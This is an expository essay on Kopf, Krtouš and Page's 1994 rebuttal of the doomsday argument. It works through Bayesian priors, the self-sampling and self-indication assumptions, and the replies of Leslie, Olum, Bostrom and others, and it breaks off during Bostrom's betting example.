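# Kopf, Krtouš and Page's 1994 rebuttal of the doomsday argument

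## The doomsday argument as it stood in 1994

According to the doomsday argument, our early place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will end sooner than we would otherwise think. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, replied that this evidence no longer supports that conclusion if we start from the probability that a human history of a given size occurs, without assuming that we are in it.

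Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page, physicists at the University of Alberta, objected to the starting point of the doomsday argument's calculation, so this section explains the calculation first.

### Bayes' rule and a lottery hat

The philosopher John Leslie, in *Anthropic Prediction*, explains the reasoning with a lottery. A hat with your name in it holds either ten names or a thousand. Before the draw, you think there is a 98% chance that it holds a thousand and a 2% chance that it holds ten. Someone then draws three names, and one is yours. Leslie asks how likely it is now that the hat held only ten.

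The 2% and the 98% are *prior* probabilities, your probabilities before you take the evidence into account. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Your chance of having your name drawn among the first three is 3/10 if the hat holds ten names and 3/1000 if it holds a thousand. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after you take the evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives it as the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one.

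$$P(\text{ten names}\mid\text{early draw})=\frac{0.02\times\frac{3}{10}}{0.02\times\frac{3}{10}+0.98\times\frac{3}{1000}}\approx 0.67$$

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 such lotteries, 2,000 have small hats and 98,000 have big ones. Your name comes out early in 600 of the small-hat lotteries and 294 of the big-hat ones, so 600 of your 894 early draws, about 67%, come from small hats.

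Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters in updating the odds, and here it is 100 to 1 in favour of the small hat. The prior odds were 49 to 1 against it, so multiplying the two makes the small hat more likely by about 2 to 1. Your name was a hundred times less likely to come out early if the hat held a thousand names, and this is true even though somebody's name had to come out early whatever the size of the hat.

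### From names to people

In the doomsday argument, people take the place of names. A *history* is one possible course of humanity, from the first human to the last. Its *total population*, N, is the number of humans who ever live in it. Your *birth rank*, N₀, is your place in the order of all human births, and a low birth rank corresponds to an early draw.

Suppose that only two totals are possible, 200 billion and 200 trillion, and that your birth rank is about 60 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, works with these figures, and so does the physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. If you are equally likely to occupy any place in the birth order, the probability of having exactly your rank is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the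 larger. The ratio is 1,000 to 1. Say that you have thought about asteroids, wars and epidemics and have settled on a prior of 1% for the smaller total. Then

$$P(200\text{ billion}\mid N_0)=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times\frac{1}{1000}}\approx 0.91.$$

What was a 1% chance is now a 91% chance. This rise in the probability of a small total population is the *doomsday shift*.

Sixty billion is a low estimate of past births. The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation, gives about 117 billion in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, and Kopf and colleagues refer to the first hundred billion or so. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use 50 billion and note that the number depends on who counts as human in prehistory. The choice of estimate doesn't affect the example, because any rank up to 200 billion is possible under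 both totals and a thousand times more likely under the smaller one.

The totals are numbers of people, so how long they would take to reach depends on the birth rate. If world population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be some 150 million births a year. The 140 billion births still to come on the smaller total would then take a little over nine centuries, and the larger total would take about 1.3 million years. A much smaller population could take far longer to reach the same 140 billion births. For this reason the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who accepts the argument, allows in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004) for a long, gradual decline in numbers as well as for a catastrophe.

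In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) answers a common initial objection, that an improbable birth rank shows nothing because every rank is improbable in a large population. He says the shift in probability comes from the difference between the two likelihoods, however small both are. He supports this with a thought experiment that Leslie also uses, in which you are in an isolation chamber with amnesia and have no idea when in human history you live. With the 1% prior from above for the smaller total, learning that your rank was five trillion would rule that total out. You should expect a rank that rules it out, since the chance of a rank within the first 200 billion is only about 1.1%. But your present 1% must equal the average of the probabilities you might end up with, each weighted by its chance. Since most discoveries would lower it to zero, the rest must raise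 it, and a rank of 60 billion raises it to 91%.

Nobody has come out of such a chamber, and we have always known roughly when we live. Bostrom replies that you need to ask whether your estimate already takes that evidence into account, regardless of when you got it. Someone who arrived at 1% by thinking about asteroids and nuclear arsenals has probably left it out.

### A shift, not a forecast

The 91% depends as much on the 1% prior probability as on the birth rank. A prior of 5%, which Bostrom uses in his chapter, gives 98%. A prior of one in a thousand gives even odds, and one in a million gives about one in a thousand, which leaves the long future almost certain.

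Leslie insists that the doomsday argument produces "only a Bayesian shift" in whatever estimate of the risk one brought to it. In his illustration, the prior probability that the human race will end by 2100 is 1%, and a human's chance of living in the 1990s is 10% if the race is short-lived and 0.1% if it is not. The posterior probability of an early end is then just above 50%. The 1% is purely an example, and news of serious efforts to reduce the risks should change the prior estimate. A birth rank alone therefore gives no date for the end of humanity. Optimism about our prospects does not answer the argument either, because it belongs in the prior, and the shift still applies.

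Leslie also concedes that the number of names left in a hat is already fixed, whereas in a radically indeterministic universe the number of people still to be born might not be. He thinks the argument survives this, at least against those who call a very long future highly probable, because calling it that already implies that chance events are unlikely to prevent it.

### Carter, Leslie, Nielsen and Gott

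Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" for the point that what we observe must be compatible with our existing to observe it, was the first to apply the same thinking to the human future. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls presenting the doomsday argument at a Cambridge meeting some forty years earlier but not publishing it. Leslie dates the lecture to 1983 and says that the printed version kept only a hint, in an appended discussion, that one might consider a man-made ecological disaster in light of the anthropic principle.

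Carter at first assumed that population grows exponentially, which makes the number of past lives roughly equal to the number of people now alive. On that assumption, growth would have to stop drastically within a few generations. United Nations population estimates then persuaded him that about ten times as many people had lived as were living, so he raised the number of future lives he expected to something like a hundred billion. That would bring the total to around the smaller figure in the example.

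Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler, set it out in print in 1989 and spent the following years answering objections. The physicist Holger Nielsen also published a version in 1989, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published another in *Nature* in May 1993. Kopf and colleagues say that Nielsen and Gott discovered the argument independently, though Bostrom suspects that Nielsen may also have got something from Tipler.

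Gott's version states no prior, although he later explained that he had assumed a particular, deliberately vague one. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95% of its existence, so its future should last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Olum reports that Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old and got a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. *The Doomsday Argument* treats the neglect of empirical priors as a crucial flaw, since a man with explosives in his truck and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its age. Leslie's version states the prior explicitly, and Carter wrote to him that it correctly represented Carter's own reasoning. The reply by Kopf, Krtouš and Page is also easiest to follow in Leslie's version.

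### The premise of a random position

The likelihoods in the example assume that you are equally likely to occupy any place in the birth order. Without this assumption, the factor of a thousand does not arise. Carter calls it a postulate, under which one has an equal prior probability of finding oneself in the situation of any comparable being (here, any human).

The premise is now usually called the *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA, Bostrom's name for the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of the set of all actual observers. "Actual" observers are people who live at some time in the history that turns out to be real, not people who merely might have lived. Nobody used the name in 1994. In 1996 Bostrom was still writing of "you as a random sample" and citing another author's "Human Randomness Assumption", but by October 2000 Olum was quoting SSA under its present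 name.

The rule treats positions as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. It does not require that anyone assigned them by lottery. Brewer and colleagues compare it to a game show with a prize behind one of three doors, where a contestant can give each door a probability of one third without believing that the producers chose the door at random.

Kopf and colleagues accept as much of this as they need. Their first assumption is that, within a history of N people, the observer is equally likely to have any birth rank from 1 to N:

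$$P(N_0\mid N)=\frac{1}{N}\ \text{ if } N\ge N_0,\qquad P(N_0\mid N)=0\ \text{ if } N<N_0.$$

This assumption is weaker than treating the observer as random in every respect, but Kopf, Krtouš and Page admit that it is still not quite realistic. A reader of their paper presumably knows English, so is unlikely to be the first human. They set this objection aside because they find it plausible, as Leslie argues, that one should pick out the observer by characteristics unconnected with birth order.

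Multiplying any prior by this likelihood rules out every total smaller than your birth rank, which nobody disputes. It also divides the weight of each remaining total by its size, which is the doomsday shift in its general form. If the birth rank only ruled out smaller totals, the 1% in the example would stay at 1%, since both totals are larger than 60 billion. The factor of 1/N still has defenders, including Brewer and colleagues, who derived it from a different starting point in 2026.

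SSA determines the likelihoods but not the prior. In the lottery, Leslie specifies that his 2% is the probability that "a hat with my name in it" holds ten names, so he assumes from the start that the name is in the hat. The 1% for humanity came from thinking about asteroids, wars and epidemics, and people don't use the fact of their own existence to work out how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth. It is therefore unclear whether the 1% is the probability that a human history ends at 200 billion people, or that the history with you in it does.

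## The paper's two priors and how the doomsday shift cancels

Kopf and colleagues give these two probabilities different symbols. P₀(N) is the probability that a human history contains N people, given that there is a human history. P(N) is the probability that you are in a history of N people, before you take your birth rank into account. P₀(N) doesn't depend on your being in the history, but to work out P(N) you also have to decide whether a larger total makes it more likely that you exist.

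Kopf, Krtouš and Page object that the doomsday argument starts from P(N), when P₀(N) would be the more natural starting point. They dated the paper 4 July 1994 and revised it slightly on 21 December 2012.

### The shift from P(N)

Assumption 1 of the paper is the premise of a random position, under which each birth rank in a history of N people has probability 1/N. The probability that the total is N and that you are the N₀th person is therefore

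$$P(N,N_0)=P(N)\times\frac{1}{N}\qquad (N\ge N_0).$$

Dividing by the sum of this quantity over all the totals that are still possible gives the posterior:

$$P(N\mid N_0)=\frac{P(N)/N}{\sum_{n\ge N_0}P(n)/n}.$$

Someone who used their birth rank only to rule out smaller totals would get P(N) over the sum of P(n), the same expression without the two divisions. Kopf, Krtouš and Page call this the naïve result. They show that the factor of 1/N always lowers the expected total, unless only one total is possible. So they agree with Leslie about what follows from P(N).

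### From P₀(N) to P(N) and back

Assumption 2 connects the two priors. Take two equally probable histories, one with N₁ people and the other with N₂. The simplest thing to assume, according to Kopf and colleagues, is that you are equally likely to be any of the N₁ + N₂ people in both. Your chance of being in each history is then proportional to its size. If the histories are not equally probable, you multiply the size by the probability:

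$$P(N)=\frac{N\,P_0(N)}{E_0},\qquad E_0=\sum_{n\ge 1} n\,P_0(n).$$

E₀, the mean of P₀, is the total population you would expect before considering your own existence. Dividing by E₀ makes the probabilities add up to one. In a note in his *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, Bostrom equates this step with his self-indication assumption.

Putting Assumption 2 into the earlier formula gives

$$\begin{aligned}P(N,N_0)&=P(N)\times\frac{1}{N}\\&=\frac{N\,P_0(N)}{E_0}\times\frac{1}{N}\\&=\frac{P_0(N)}{E_0}\qquad (N\ge N_0).\end{aligned}$$

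The N from Assumption 2 has cancelled the 1/N from Assumption 1. To get the posterior, divide by the sum over all totals of at least N₀. Every term contains the same E₀, so that cancels too:

$$P(N\mid N_0)=\frac{P_0(N)}{\sum_{n\ge N_0}P_0(n)}.$$

The posterior distribution is P₀ with totals smaller than your birth rank removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. Your birth rank has no other effect.

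If P₀ is 1% for the earlier total of 200 billion people and 99% for the total of 200 trillion, the odds against the smaller total are 99 to 1. The larger total includes a thousand times as many people you could be, so under Assumption 2 the odds lengthen to 99,000 to 1, and P(N) for the smaller total is about 0.001%. You then learn that your birth rank is about 60 billion. That rank is a thousand times as likely if the total is the smaller one, so the odds return to 99 to 1 and the probability to 1%.

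The doomsday argument's factor of a thousand is still in this calculation. It gave 91% earlier because the 1% was used as P(N). Someone who accepts Assumption 2 therefore need not dispute the arithmetic of the doomsday shift, which turns P(N) back into P₀(N). But they must accept that, before considering their birth rank, they should be 99.999% sure of the larger total merely because they exist.

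### Two roads

The paper illustrates the cancellation with two north-south roads, one with many more houses than the other. Suppose the short road has 10 houses and the long road has 1,000, numbered from the north end. If you pick a road at random, each has a probability of 1/2. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, the probability that it is on the short road is 10/1,010, or about 1%.

Suppose the house you picked is number 7. A random house on the short road has a 1/10 chance of being number 7, and one on the long road has a 1/1,000 chance. Multiplying these by the roads' prior probabilities, 10/1,010 and 1,000/1,010, gives 1/1,010 in both cases. The two roads are now equally likely because each has exactly one house with that number.

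But you could also arrive at number 7 by tossing a coin to choose a road and then picking a house at random on that road. The probability of reaching number 7 is now 1/2 × 1/10 by the short road and 1/2 × 1/1,000 by the long one, so you should be 99% confident that you are on the short road. *The Doomsday Argument* has an example with the same structure, in which a coin toss selects one of two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million. If a random draw from the selected urn produces ball 7, that urn almost certainly holds ten balls.

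Both calculations are correct for their own way of choosing a house, but the road example doesn't show which way resembles being born. Both roads exist, whereas perhaps only one of the possible human histories ever happens. A defender of the doomsday argument can say that chance first determines which history is real, as the coin determines the road, and that you are then a random person in that history.

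Olum has a version in which only one group exists. An experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If she drew her subjects at random from a very large pool, you were a hundred times more likely to be chosen on tails, which cancels the evidence from your room number and leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. If she had promised to include you however the coin landed, taking part is no evidence about the toss, and your room number raises the probability of heads to 99%. So the cancellation works even when only one group exists, as long as you could have been left out.

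### Assumption 3

Kopf and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption in place of the first two. Assumption 3 treats the total population and your birth rank as independent, except that your rank cannot exceed the total:

$$P(N,N_0)=P_0(N)\,p_0(N_0)\qquad (N_0\le N).$$

Here p₀(N₀) is the prior probability that you are the N₀th person in a history with at least N₀ people. Once you know your rank, p₀(N₀) is a constant that multiplies the probability of every total still possible. It cancels when you normalize, so the posterior is again P₀ restricted to totals of at least N₀.

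This works even if some ranks are more likely than others, as they are for an observer who reads English. Assumption 3 fails if the observer's characteristics are evidence about the total as well as the rank. The paper's example is a person who knows about nuclear weapons. Such a person probably lives after the weapons were invented and in a history that they might end.

Independence sounds like a modest thing to assume, but it brings back the weighting by population. To recover P(N) from Assumption 3, add up the probabilities of all the ranks you could have:

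$$P(N)=P_0(N)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_0(k).$$

The sum has more terms in a larger history, so it never falls as N rises. If Assumption 1 also holds, every rank within a given history is equally likely, and p₀ must be a constant, c. The sum is then cN, so P(N) = cN·P₀(N), and the probabilities add up to one only if c = 1/E₀. This is Assumption 2. Anyone who accepts a random position and wants to keep the doomsday shift must therefore reject Assumption 3 as well.

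Assumption 2 also breaks down if E₀ is infinite. Suppose P₀(N) is proportional to 1/N² with no upper limit. These probabilities have a finite sum, but multiplying each by N gives terms proportional to 1/N, whose sum is infinite, so no constant can turn them into probabilities. The final formula still makes sense, because removing the values of N below N₀ and rescaling P₀ gives a valid distribution. Assumption 3 can still lead to this formula if p₀ falls quickly enough at high ranks, but this requires giving up Assumption 1.

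### When the shift would matter

The doomsday shift may make little difference even for someone who insists on starting from P(N). To see when it matters, Kopf and colleagues suppose that P(N) is proportional to $N^{-s}$ up to some limit L, far above N₀. A higher s gives more probability to small totals. A population that grows exponentially until a random disaster destroys it would produce such a distribution, but they use it only as an illustration.

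If the birth rank merely rules out smaller totals, the expected total is approximately

$$E(N\mid N\ge N_0)\simeq\frac{s-1}{s-2}\cdot\frac{N_0^{2-s}-L^{2-s}}{N_0^{1-s}-L^{1-s}}.$$

With the factor of 1/N included, it is approximately

$$E(N\mid N_0)\simeq\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{N_0^{1-s}-L^{1-s}}{N_0^{-s}-L^{-s}}.$$

With L at 10,000N₀, these formulas (and their limiting form at s = 1) give the following expected totals.

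| s | Ruling out smaller totals only | With the doomsday shift |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 6,700N₀ | about 5,000N₀ |
| 0.5 | about 3,400N₀ | about 100N₀ |
| 1 | about 1,100N₀ | about 9N₀ |
| 1.5 | about 100N₀ | about 3N₀ |
| 3 | about 2N₀ | about 1.5N₀ |

At s = 3, the expected total is close to the number of people born so far whether or not you make the shift. At s = 0.5 the shift is large, but a hundred times as many people as have lived already is hardly imminent doom. Only for s between roughly 1 and 2 do you need the doomsday argument to conclude that the end is near. (For that range the paper also prints a shortcut for the first expectation, with the wrong exponents. It should be $(s-1)N_0^{s-1}L^{2-s}/(2-s)$.)

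Kopf, Krtouš and Page conclude that P(N) must have "a rather restricted form" for the shift to have a significant effect. That is true of power laws, but in the example with two totals, which isn't a power law, the shift raised a probability from 1% to 91%. Olum thinks a sensible estimate of our future has two peaks, since we may destroy ourselves fairly soon but could last a very long time if we survive that period and colonise the galaxy. Such a prior is much more like the two-total example than a smooth curve, so someone who starts from P(N) can't count on the shift being small.

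### Gott's prior

The vague prior that Gott adopted after publishing his argument corresponds to s = 1 with no upper limit, so P(N) is proportional to 1/N. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) explains that this makes N equally likely to fall in any interval of the same logarithmic width, such as any factor of ten. The sum of 1/N is infinite, so this prior is not a proper probability distribution, but multiplying it by the likelihood gives 1/N², which has a finite sum. The posterior probability that the total exceeds M is then N₀/M, so there is a 10% chance of a total above 10N₀ and a 2.5% chance of one above 40N₀. The 2.5% figure matches the upper end of Gott's 95% range, where 39 times as many people are still to come as have already lived.

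Kopf and colleagues allow that this prior may be reasonable for someone who knows only that N is positive, but they think it would be more natural to apply it to P₀(N). Doing so removes the prediction. The posterior becomes 1/N cut off below N₀, and its sum is still infinite, so it gives no probabilities without an upper limit on N. Olum reports that Gott recommended a limit of 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years for durations. With a comparable limit on the number of people, the chance that humanity ends before its total grows tenfold would be about one in five million, instead of 90%.

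*The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* defends Gott's version against Olum by arguing that 1/N represents complete ignorance of N. But if the ignorance is about how many people a human history contains, it seems to belong in P₀.

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, found the same cancellation for lengths of time. Something you come across at a random moment is more likely to be long-lasting, because long-lasting things are under way at more moments. Knowing that the thing is still going on therefore weights each possible duration T by T. Learning its age then brings in a factor of 1/T, which cancels that weighting. Gott's rule follows only if the basic prior is proportional to 1/T². In terms of people, this is the P₀ that Assumption 2 requires for P(N) to be Gott's 1/N.

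In some cases nobody disputes the weighting. Olum considers a radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory, whose past can somehow be traced. Its chance of decaying in the next hour doesn't depend on its age, and including the factor of 1/T without the compensating T gives the wrong answer. But the physicist who finds the nucleus would have been in the laboratory even if it had already decayed. Nobody observes the human race from a position like that, so this example doesn't establish that the compensating factor of N applies to people.

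### Is P₀ basic enough?

Kopf and colleagues call P₀ more basic because a theory of human histories, if we had one, would give P₀ directly, whereas P(N) would need a further assumption about the observer. This seems right as far as it goes. The 1% that people reach by thinking about asteroids and wars looks much more like a value of P₀ than of P(N).

Distinguishing the two priors isn't enough to stop the doomsday argument. Leslie can agree that P₀ is 1% and then say that your existence favours neither total, so that P(N) is also 1%. Your birth rank then raises the probability to 91%, just as before. Assumption 2 or Assumption 3 blocks this reasoning, but the paper's main support for Assumption 2 is that it is the simplest extension of Assumption 1. That extension spreads your probability over people in rival histories, many of whom may never live, whereas Assumption 1 spreads it only over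 people who live in the same history.

The mathematician Barlow gives a better reason in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024). He imagines an outside observer who exists whatever happens and who telephones numbered cells, some occupied by people who don't know their cell's number. If someone answers, the caller learns that this cell is occupied, and the occupant learns which cell it is. They can share everything they know, so Barlow proposes that they should assign the same probabilities to facts about the experiment. He proves that if each occupant is also equally likely to be in any of the occupied cells, then one must weight each possible population by its size, as in Assumption 2. When the cells fill in order, as births do, his principle amounts to the two observers agreeing on the chances of future events.

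In the human case, suppose an outsider gives the smaller total a 1% chance, then hears that the 60 billionth person has been born. She stays at 1%, because both totals are still possible. The 60 billionth person, reasoning as Leslie does, says 91%. Neither can tell the other anything that would explain the difference. Barlow proves that three conditions cannot all hold unless the number of people is fixed in advance: positions are equally likely, the person agrees with the outsider, and P(N) = P₀(N). His proof covers a finite number of possible positions, and he notes that some philosophers reject principles like his. Still, anyone who accepts the doomsday shift has to explain why two people with the same information should disagree so much about the future.

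Brewer and colleagues nevertheless keep the factor of 1/N. They define you by everything you know about yourself, including your birth rank. Such a person could appear at only one place in history, so your existence rules out totals below N₀ but does not otherwise favour large ones. They then multiply by a separate factor of 1/N for your being this person out of the N who live. If the description left out your rank, you could appear at any of N places, which would give a factor of N. Learning your rank would then bring in a second 1/N to cancel it, so one factor of 1/N remains either way. In the 1994 paper's terms, they reject Assumption 3, because their probability for a given rank still depends on the total.

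Kopf and colleagues say they have shown only that the doomsday argument is unnecessary if one starts from P₀(N). They do not claim to have proved it "absolutely wrong", since one can always start from P(N) instead. They also do not promise a long future, and they list overpopulation, pollution, disease and weapons among the reasons to think that human history could end rather soon. All of these reasons belong in P₀. If P₀(N) is proportional to $1/N^{2.5}$, for instance, there is about a 65% chance that humanity will end before its total reaches twice our birth rank, even without the doomsday argument. This is the s = 1.5 case in the table, where the expected total is about 3N₀.

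Carter, Leslie and Gott all sent lengthy responses to the first draft and remained unconvinced. Leslie had discussed the objection in print two years earlier and rejected it because he thought it treated people as if they had once been souls hoping for bodies.

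## Leslie's reply in The End of the World

### A lottery with no one waiting

Leslie's remark about souls comes from a 1992 article in *Mind*, which Kopf and colleagues found only after they had worked out their own objection. There he considers the idea that a larger race offers more chances to be born, and that this offsets the low probability of being born early. He replies that birth is not like an ordinary lottery, in which the same crowd exists whether or not its members get tickets. If a thousand people are waiting and the organisers hand out either ten tickets or a thousand, getting a ticket is good evidence that they handed out a thousand. But nobody waits to be born, and Leslie thinks it wrong to treat ourselves as former "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". If he is right, a larger total doesn't make your existence more likely, and P(N) equals P₀(N).

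Kopf, Krtouš and Page answer only that this takes the argument beyond its simple setting and raises the question of how to choose between P(N) and P₀(N), which they leave for another occasion. This answer is weak because their own objection depends on that choice. Long discussions with Leslie had prompted the paper, and the responses to their first draft did not persuade them to drop the objection.

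Leslie had a similar dispute with the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992. The economist Hanson (1998) quotes part of Leslie's side in *Re: Doomsday Example*. Leslie wrote that Dieks would be obviously wrong if he meant only that more observers give you more opportunities to be an observer rather than something like an unconscious collection of atoms. Such collections observe nothing, so Leslie leaves them out of calculations of what observers should expect to observe.

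Hanson disagrees. He thinks a prior over possible universes should follow the physics and be neutral about whether a given set of atoms forms an observer. We can sensibly ask what would have happened to the material in his body if humans had never evolved, and in this sense he says he could have been a rock. The entrants in Leslie's lottery are then lumps of matter. Suppose every possible history contains the same number of lumps, M, and you could have been any of them. Your chance of being a person is then N/M, which is proportional to the total population, as Assumption 2 requires. But this argument requires that a person could have been a rock, and Hanson allows that this may misuse the word "I".

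Dieks later offered an argument that doesn't depend on any crowd. In *The Probability of Doom*, Dieks (2001) calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates one probability to another without establishing what either should be. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005), he adds that our ordinary estimates already take the date into account. We can use a probability from science to predict an event because we know that we live now, before the event might happen.

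In the example with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, the 1% would then be the probability of the smaller total for someone who knows that she is among the first 200 billion people. Suppose she forgets when she lives, and let d be the probability she should now give the smaller total. If she is equally likely to have any place in the birth order, her chance of being that early in the larger history is 1/1,000, so

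$$\frac{d}{d+(1-d)\times\frac{1}{1000}}=0.01.$$

This makes d about 0.001%, the same value that Assumption 2 gave for P(N). When she remembers the date, she goes back to 1%.

So the cancellation doesn't require souls that exist before birth. It follows from the premise of a random position, which Leslie accepts, and a rule that the 1% is the probability for someone who already knows roughly when she lives. Leslie can reject the rule, as Bostrom does when he says that people who think about asteroids and arsenals probably haven't taken their birth rank into account. Dieks seems to be right about many hazards, since an astronomer who estimates the chance of an asteroid strike in the coming century starts from a known date.

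### Two races that both exist

In *Anthropic Prediction* (1994), Leslie discusses a case that he thinks especially needs an answer. A gigantic universe contains two human races, one of which ends in 2100 while the other lasts immensely longer. If equally many people live before 2100 in each race, someone who lives before 2100 is equally likely to belong to either, and there is no doomsday shift. Leslie answers that a human in such a universe should expect to live after 2100, in the long-lasting race. The fact that we live before 2100 therefore suggests that the universe is not like that.

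Suppose the two races have totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion. Only about 0.2% of people are then among the first 200 billion of their race, whereas everyone would be if both races were short-lived. A low birth rank is therefore about 500 times as likely if both are short-lived. Leslie is right that this counts against the mixed universe, at least for someone who gives populous universes no extra weight. But if a person already knows that there is one race of each kind, it doesn't help her work out which one she is in.

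In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom considers a case of this kind with a million small civilisations and a million large ones. Suppose you give a 1% chance to ours being small. Almost everybody belongs to a large civilisation, so being human rather than a member of another species multiplies the odds that humanity is large by a thousand. Your low birth rank then returns the chance that humanity is small to 1%, as in the 1994 calculation. However, if you only suspect that there are other civilisations and don't know what fraction of them are small, a low rank is evidence that the fraction is higher than you thought. This agrees with Leslie's answer.

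*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes a version in which a fair coin decides the fate of each civilisation in an infinite cosmos once its population reaches 200 billion. Heads destroys it immediately, and tails lets it grow to 200 trillion. The same cancellation makes your own civilisation equally likely to meet either fate. But the coin fixes the proportion of short-lived civilisations, which we don't know in reality.

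Leslie denies that one has to take other civilisations into account, and Bostrom thinks he is mistaken. Olum objects to the view that they matter, because our estimate of humanity's prospects would then depend on whether there is life in regions that can never affect us, which he finds very strange.

### God's coin toss

In *The End of the World*, Leslie (1996) also discusses a case in which only one group of people ever exists. Bostrom cites pages 224 to 228 of the book for Leslie's argument against the self-indication assumption, the rule that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. As Bostrom and Olum report them, Leslie's arguments there apply to anyone who gives such hypotheses extra weight, including both Dieks and Kopf, Krtouš and Page.

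In Olum's version of the case, God takes the experimenter's place, creating ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You are again in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie would have you start at 1/2 for heads, because the coin is fair, and your room number then makes you 99% confident of heads. Bostrom explains this starting point by saying that merely possible people don't find themselves anywhere, and that you could only have found yourself alive, so being alive is no evidence about the coin. Olum thinks you should start at 99% for tails, since a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. Your room number then brings you to 1/2.

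In the laboratory version, Olum's answer is right if the experimenter draws her subjects at random from a pool, and Leslie's is right if she has promised you a place. Olum argues that only the random draw treats everyone alike, because all the subjects can reason in the same way before they look at their room numbers. The experimenter can promise places to at most ten people, since there are only ten places if the coin lands heads, so if it lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand subjects had no such promise. According to Olum, to reach Leslie's answer you must think that God was bound to create you however the coin landed, and that on tails he would also create many people he was not bound to create. Pointing out that you exist doesn't help Leslie's case, because a subject in the random draw can equally point out that she was drawn.

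Leslie could reply that neither experiment is like God's coin toss, because both begin with people who already exist. Olum's point about symmetry still holds if you replace the pool with a list. Suppose the list describes the thousand people God would create on tails, and that on heads he would create ten of them without favouring anyone. Each person on the list then has a 1% chance of existing on heads and is certain to exist on tails. Nobody on the list has to exist beforehand, with or without a body. But Leslie need not accept that the ten would come from the same list, or that "you" refers to anyone on it before you exist. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, examines several arguments for the self-indication assumption and finds them flawed or at best inconclusive.

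Olum also objects that Leslie's answer has a strange jump. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates fewer. Before you see your room number, Leslie's probability for heads stays at 1/2 as the number created by heads shrinks to one, then drops to zero when heads creates nobody. If you weight by population, the probability falls gradually, to about one in ten billion when heads creates one person. Leslie can defend this odd-looking jump, because your existence rules out heads only when heads would have created nobody.

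### Marochnik's planets

Olum reports that on page 226 Leslie discusses Marochnik's suggestion that planets, and therefore observers, occur only around stars near corotation. This is the distance from the centre of the galaxy at which stars orbit at the same angular speed as the spiral arms. If Marochnik had suggested this before anyone knew where the Sun was, and astronomers had then found it close to that distance, the discovery would look like important support for his theory. Leslie complains that if we give extra weight to theories that predict more observers, we have no reason to prefer Marochnik's theory to one that puts planets throughout the galaxy.

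Suppose that one star in a hundred is near corotation and that the two theories initially seem equally plausible. The theory with planets everywhere allows a hundred times as many observers, so the extra weight makes it a hundred times as probable as Marochnik's. But the Sun's position is a hundred times as likely on Marochnik's theory, so the two become equally probable again.

Olum accepts this result, though he admits it is quite counterintuitive. But he argues that the discovery does support Marochnik's theory, raising its probability from about 1% to 50%. If 50% still seems low after a correct prediction, that is because the theory was so improbable beforehand. Olum compares the case to a universe in which half the galaxies have planets everywhere and half have them only in one special zone. Each kind of galaxy contains half the planets in that zone, so finding yourself there doesn't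 tell you which kind you live in.

This comparison will not convince Leslie, since both kinds of galaxy exist in it, whereas at most one of the two theories is true. But his example has the same structure as the doomsday argument, with Marochnik's theory corresponding to the short history and the Sun's position to a low birth rank. Anyone who feels sure that the Sun's position should make Marochnik's theory the more probable one is already reasoning as the doomsday argument requires. The example therefore shows a real drawback of weighting by population, but it isn't independent evidence that the weighting is wrong.

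### Betting on a single toss

If God tossed his coin many times, there would be many groups of ten and many groups of a thousand. Leslie agrees that someone in one of the first ten rooms should then think they are about equally likely to be in either kind of group. For a single toss, he still holds that they should be 99% confident that the group has ten people. On page 228 he rejects the idea that in such cases we should estimate probabilities by asking which bets would win the most money over endless repetitions.

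Bostrom had put the betting argument to Leslie with a story about four buildings of a hundred floors each. Three have a sleeping person on every floor, and the fourth has people only on the bottom three floors. The experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. You wake up and find that you are on the second floor. If you reason as in the doomsday argument, you start with a 75% chance that your building is full, and learning your floor reduces it to about 8%. You would then accept a bet that pays you $100 if the building holds three people and costs you $1,000 if it holds a hundred.

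Suppose everyone on the bottom three floors accepts the same bet. Over four typical days the experimenter picks a full building three times and wins $9,000, then loses $300 on the fourth day, for a profit of $8,700. (Bostrom's essay swaps the two payoffs, but only this version produces his $8,700.) Nine of the twelve people who take the bet are in full buildings, so the right probability is 75%.

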